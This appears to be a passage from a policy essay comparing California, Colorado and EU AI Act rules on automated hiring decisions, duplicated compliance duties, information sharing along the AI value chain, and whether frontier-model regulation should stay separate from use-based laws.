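California's new rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they apply only where a business uses a system's output without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if they understand the output, analyse it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. If such a person makes the hiring decision, the rules do not apply.

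Colorado's attorney general must still settle some details. The draft rules of October 2026 include a presumption about when technology materially influences a decision. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the state should narrow this presumption to match the statute, and should wait at least a year after publishing the final rules before the duties begin. The privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy groups want stronger rules. Some presumption seems useful, because an employer can easily claim that a score barely mattered, and a rejected applicant can do little to prove otherwise.

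### Double duties

Separate tracks can burden the same company twice. If a company builds a recruitment agent on its own leading model, the EU Act requires it to manage both the agent's risks to applicants and the model's systemic risks. Both sets of duties include cybersecurity and reporting serious incidents. If one company builds the model and another builds the agent, each has mainly its own duties to meet. The duplication therefore falls mostly on the largest developers, which can best afford the extra compliance costs.

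Legislators can reduce duplicate work by letting companies use the same document to comply with more than one law. HB 1709 would have accepted an impact assessment that a company had written for another law, if it was reasonably similar in scope and effect to the one the bill required. Colorado accepts a lender's notice under federal credit law if it also meets the state's requirements.

The EU could likewise accept one security test for both tracks. But testing whether a model can help make a pathogen doesn't show whether an agent ranks older applicants unfairly, so a company that creates both dangers has to test for each.

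### How information reaches the deployer

Dividing duties between companies can also leave one company with a duty and another with the knowledge needed to meet it. In the earlier recruitment example, the bank must supervise the tool and the toolmaker must test it, but only the model company knows how it trained the model.

Under the EU Act, information passes along this chain step by step. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the model company to keep up-to-date documents for firms that want to build on its model. The documents must give these firms a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own duties. *Annex XII* sets the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it can go into. Regulators can request a separate set of documents.

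Because the recruitment tool is high-risk, Article 25(4) requires suppliers of its components, including models, to agree in writing with the toolmaker on the information and technical help the toolmaker needs, as CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains. The toolmaker then gives the bank instructions for interpreting the results and using the tool properly. A rejected applicant can ask the bank to explain the tool's role in the decision.

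The chain can break even if everyone obeys the law. Suppose the tool gives applicants over 50 unfairly low scores. The model company may warn of bias in general in its documents, but it has probably never tested how age affects its model's ranking of bank clerks. The toolmaker can discover the bias by testing its own product. But it cannot easily predict whether the problem will return when the model company updates the model, so it needs prompt notice of changes as well as good documents at the start.

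Trade secrets limit what the model company has to disclose. A&O Shearman's *AI and accountability* adds that open models may qualify for exceptions to some transparency requirements. A toolmaker can run an open model on its own computers and test it thoroughly, but the tests won't necessarily show what data it was trained on.

The bank has a bigger problem if it drops the recruitment tool and ranks applicants with a general chatbot. The European Commission's *Article 25* explains that after such a change, the original provider no longer has a provider's duties but must still cooperate and supply the necessary information. But the Act as adopted in 2024 lifted that requirement if the provider had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. The bank could then have a provider's duties without a provider's knowledge of the system. That is harsh, but it gives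 the bank a strong reason to buy a tool made for recruitment.

MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to extend the duty to cooperate to cover providers of general-purpose models, with penalties for breaches. This suggests that the officials thought the existing duties were too weak.

Colorado requires developers to describe a tool's intended uses, known harmful uses, training data and limitations. Developers must also give notice of material updates and tell deployers when they withhold information that deployers need for their own disclosures. But a deployer has to give a rejected applicant some of the details, such as the sources of the personal data, only if the developer has supplied them. If the developer supplies too little, the applicant may not learn enough to challenge the result.

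Liability gives developers another reason to share what they know. In discrimination cases, Colorado courts will divide fault between developer and deployer according to each one's part in the violation, and generally neither can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other. But a developer is liable only when the deployer uses the tool as the developer intended or agreed, so it has less reason to help a customer who uses the tool for something else.

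### Whether to keep the layers apart

Maldonado wants laws on the most capable models to deal only with the exceptional dangers those models create. Laws on use, such as Colorado's, would cover discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data. The two sets of laws could refer to each other where necessary, but Maldonado worries that if lawmakers merged them, the frontier model category would become a catch-all.

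Ebers, who criticises the EU's list of uses for resting on thin evidence, doubts that the chapter on general-purpose models fits a risk-based law, which he thinks should regulate applications rather than the technology. In his view, precise standards are hard to set for a model with no single application, and the Act's broad definition of systemic risk leaves providers without guidance on what to prevent.

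Ebers also considers the compute threshold arbitrary, and writes that France and Germany lobbied to keep two European startups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below it. He would keep the chapter, but wants the Commission to base the threshold on evidence and help develop a common method for assessing systemic risk.

The complaint about guidance has lost some of its force since the Code of Practice named four systemic risks. The more basic objection applies equally to the list of uses, which, as Ebers himself points out, does not measure the probability of harm from a particular system either. Risk depends on both use and capability, so leaving out capability would not bring the law closer to measuring it. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is dangerous before anyone builds an application on it. The criticism of the threshold is stronger, but it is a reason to improve the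 threshold, not to drop the chapter on models. Maldonado therefore has the better argument on whether models need rules of their own.

Maldonado's division has a gap. It assigns catastrophes to the laws on models, but the weak grid controller could cause one because of where people use it. California already has both layers, in SB 53 and its rules on automated decisions, but neither covers the controller. The model is far too small for SB 53, and the rules on automated decisions concern personal information and decisions about things like jobs, loans and housing.

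If the chatbot and the internal model exceed 10^26 FLOP, California's two layers cover two of the four dangerous systems in the example, no more than classifying by capability alone would. Laws on the electricity supply may cover the controller, though legislators mostly wrote them without AI in mind. The EU's two tracks can cover the controller because legislators put critical infrastructure on the list of uses, and California's legislators could do the same.
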